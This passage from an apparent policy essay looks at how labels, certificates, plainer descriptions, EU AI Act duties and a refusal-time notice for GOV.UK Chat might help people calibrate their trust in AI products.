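| Lemons out of ten | A random system is right | A "high accuracy" system is right | Extra right answers per ten decisions with labels |
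|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 0.3 (not significant) |

The labels had no clear effect on how often people used AI, but they steered people away from low-quality systems. Of all the remedies here, labels are the clearest case of lowering reliance on weak systems without lowering reliance on all systems.

Labels didn't help people learn when to avoid the market altogether. With nine lemons, even a system with a high score was right only about a third of the time, and people would usually have done better on their own. They still delegated about a third of their decisions, with or without labels. Without labels, they learned little about how common lemons were, although they saw after every decision whether the answer was right.

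Full information didn't produce ideal behaviour either. Thirty people could also see which systems would do well outside the test, so they could always tell the one good system from the nine lemons, but they used AI for only 57.7% of their decisions. They may have overrated their own judgement or preferred to stay in control. Self-rated AI literacy didn't predict how often people delegated, although those who rated themselves higher earned more.

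The lemons with high scores most closely match the teacher's problem, because a true figure can mislead when it comes from different conditions. If two products use the same model, a label showing the model's test score would be the same on both, and she would learn nothing from it about their safeguards. GOV.UK Chat's 90% figure is more useful, but it applies only to GOV.UK Chat.

The people using a system can also change the result. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment by Bean and colleagues in which language models working alone identified the relevant medical conditions in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people using their ordinary resources. A "95% accurate" label would have badly misled users about the results they could expect, even though it was true of the models alone.

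### Certificates and plainer descriptions

A certificate from an independent body would save people from interpreting figures. The evidence Erlei and colleagues cite comes from other markets, so it is only suggestive for AI. Hygiene ratings improved restaurant kitchens and led customers to choose cleaner restaurants. Public report cards in healthcare influenced patients' choices, but also gave providers a reason to avoid patients who would hurt their scores. When nutrition labels were voluntary, makers of unhealthy food often left them off.

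A certificate would raise trust in the systems that have one and could lower trust in those that don't. Whether it made people's trust better calibrated would depend on their noticing when a certificate was missing. The teacher might see a certificate on GOV.UK Chat every week and never notice that her general assistant lacked one.

A certificate would also have to cover a particular version of a product. One based on the trial of the scripted version of the Tessa chatbot, for example, would have been out of date once Tessa began generating its own answers.

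Some critics would instead change how software is described, arguing that people trust it too much when it is described as if it thinks or decides. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested this with 954 people, who read about pairs of invented products, such as two legal advice tools or two tutoring apps. In each pair, one description used human terms for what the product did and the other didn't, and the researchers randomized which product got which. Participants then chose the product they would be more likely to trust.

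People chose the product with the human-like description 51% of the time when thinking of themselves as users. With nearly 5,000 choices, a large overall effect is very unlikely, but the effect varied by product. Human-like language made people more likely to choose each of the two recommendation tools and each of the two personal assistants. It also made them more likely to choose one of the two legal tools, but less likely to choose the other.

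Plainer descriptions would probably not lower trust much in general, and there's no sign that they would lower it mainly where a system is weak. The experiment was limited because participants had to choose one product even if they distrusted both, and they never used either. How a product looks and behaves may matter more than how it is described, as the human-like "Morgan" in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment suggests.

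### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act covers automation bias, transparency and AI literacy, but gives ordinary users little information about safeguards. An amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed some of the Act's duties and left others in place.

The Act's rules on human oversight explicitly mention automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system too much. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a benefit, must design them so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of this tendency. The amendments extended the deadlines for high-risk systems, as Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes, so most of these duties will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products already covered by EU safety law from 2 August 2028. Even then, the duties will protect people mainly through the official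 or manager who oversees the system. A chatbot that only explains government guidance would probably not count as high-risk.

The EU AI Act's main transparency duty for chatbots requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The amendments delayed a separate duty to mark AI-generated content until 2 December 2026, but only for systems already on the market. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms in its guidance *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the delay doesn't extend to the other transparency duties.

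The original Act's AI literacy duty required organisations to make sure that their staff, and others who operated AI for them, understood it well enough. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says that the duty remains in revised form, and Lewis Silkin calls the new version a relaxation. The original duty didn't cover an organisation's customers, so it would not have helped someone in the teacher's position.

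The Act also requires companies that make general-purpose models to explain the models' abilities and limits to the businesses that build products on them. Neither the model makers nor these businesses have to tell users that the same model may behave differently in another product. A company could therefore meet all of these duties while its customers believed that its chatbot's safeguards were part of the model.

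Requiring systems to disclose that they are AI might even slightly encourage spillover. A guarded chatbot and a general assistant would carry the same label, and people in the experiments by Longoni and colleagues generalised more between algorithms that seemed alike. Nobody appears to have tested whether the label has this effect.

Responsibility for mistakes can also differ between products. Blanchard and colleagues describe *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its website's chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the site. A passenger who got the same wrong answer from a general assistant would probably have had no claim against the airline.

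### A notice for the moment of refusal

Existing notices mostly warn that AI can make mistakes, as GOV.UK Chat's redesigned introduction did, or state what a particular product can't do, as the American advertising decision on Microsoft's Copilot recommended. Few notices say that a product's safeguards may be missing from another product that uses the same model.

GOV.UK Chat could say so when it declines a question, which is when the teacher is most likely to open another app. The message might read:

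> GOV.UK Chat can't advise on this. It answers only from GOV.UK pages, and software checks each answer before you see it. About 1 answer in 10 still has a mistake or leaves something out. Other AI apps may use the same AI model without these checks, so good answers here don't show how well those apps will answer your question.

The evidence supports some features of this notice. It is specific, like the descriptions of typical mistakes that helped people spot errors, and it gives a figure for the product the reader is using. It also draws attention to something the reader hasn't seen, like the reminder that helped people in Enke's experiment.

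The notice doesn't describe other apps as less accurate, because that could be false. A general assistant has its own safeguards, may search the web, and might handle some questions better than GOV.UK Chat does. The drawback is that the notice gives no accuracy figure for the assistant. The teacher would know that her experience is a poor guide but would still have to guess how much to trust the new app.

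The biggest danger is that the notice would make the tool seem safer. Blanchard and colleagues point out that promoting an AI tool as already vetted encourages people to treat its answers as checked. In the IIHS survey of regular users, most drivers also said that safeguards made them feel safer. Someone who reads that software checks every GOV.UK Chat answer may stop following the links, even if she reads in the next sentence that one answer in ten is flawed.

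The example from the section on checking shows how this could outweigh the benefit. Suppose 10% of GOV.UK Chat's answers are wrong and 15% of the assistant's are. On the same figures, and after allowing for the teacher's time, she gains £4 on average from checking a GOV.UK Chat answer and £8 from checking one of the assistant's. So if the notice made her stop checking 20 answers from GOV.UK Chat and start checking five from the assistant, she would lose £80 and gain £40.

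Showing the notice only after a refusal should reduce this danger, because she would see it less often and not while reading one of GOV.UK Chat's answers. The sentence about software checks could also be cut, leaving only the error rate and the warning about other apps, but then the reader would have no reason to think that the other apps might differ.

The notice could also encourage people to use the less constrained system, because someone who has just failed to get an answer learns that other apps use the same model without the restrictions. The draft notice therefore doesn't name Claude, although *About GOV.UK Chat* does.

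The government could test the notice by showing it to a random third of the people whose questions GOV.UK Chat declines. Another third would see a general warning that AI can make mistakes, and the rest would see the usual refusal. Researchers could ask everyone how many out of 100 tax questions they expect GOV.UK Chat to answer correctly, and how many they expect a general assistant to. They could also show everyone a few answers from an assistant, some of them wrong, with an easy way to check each one. The app could record whether people who saw the notice followed fewer of GOV.UK Chat's own links in the following weeks. If they did, and checked the assistant's answers no more often, the notice would have done more harm than good.
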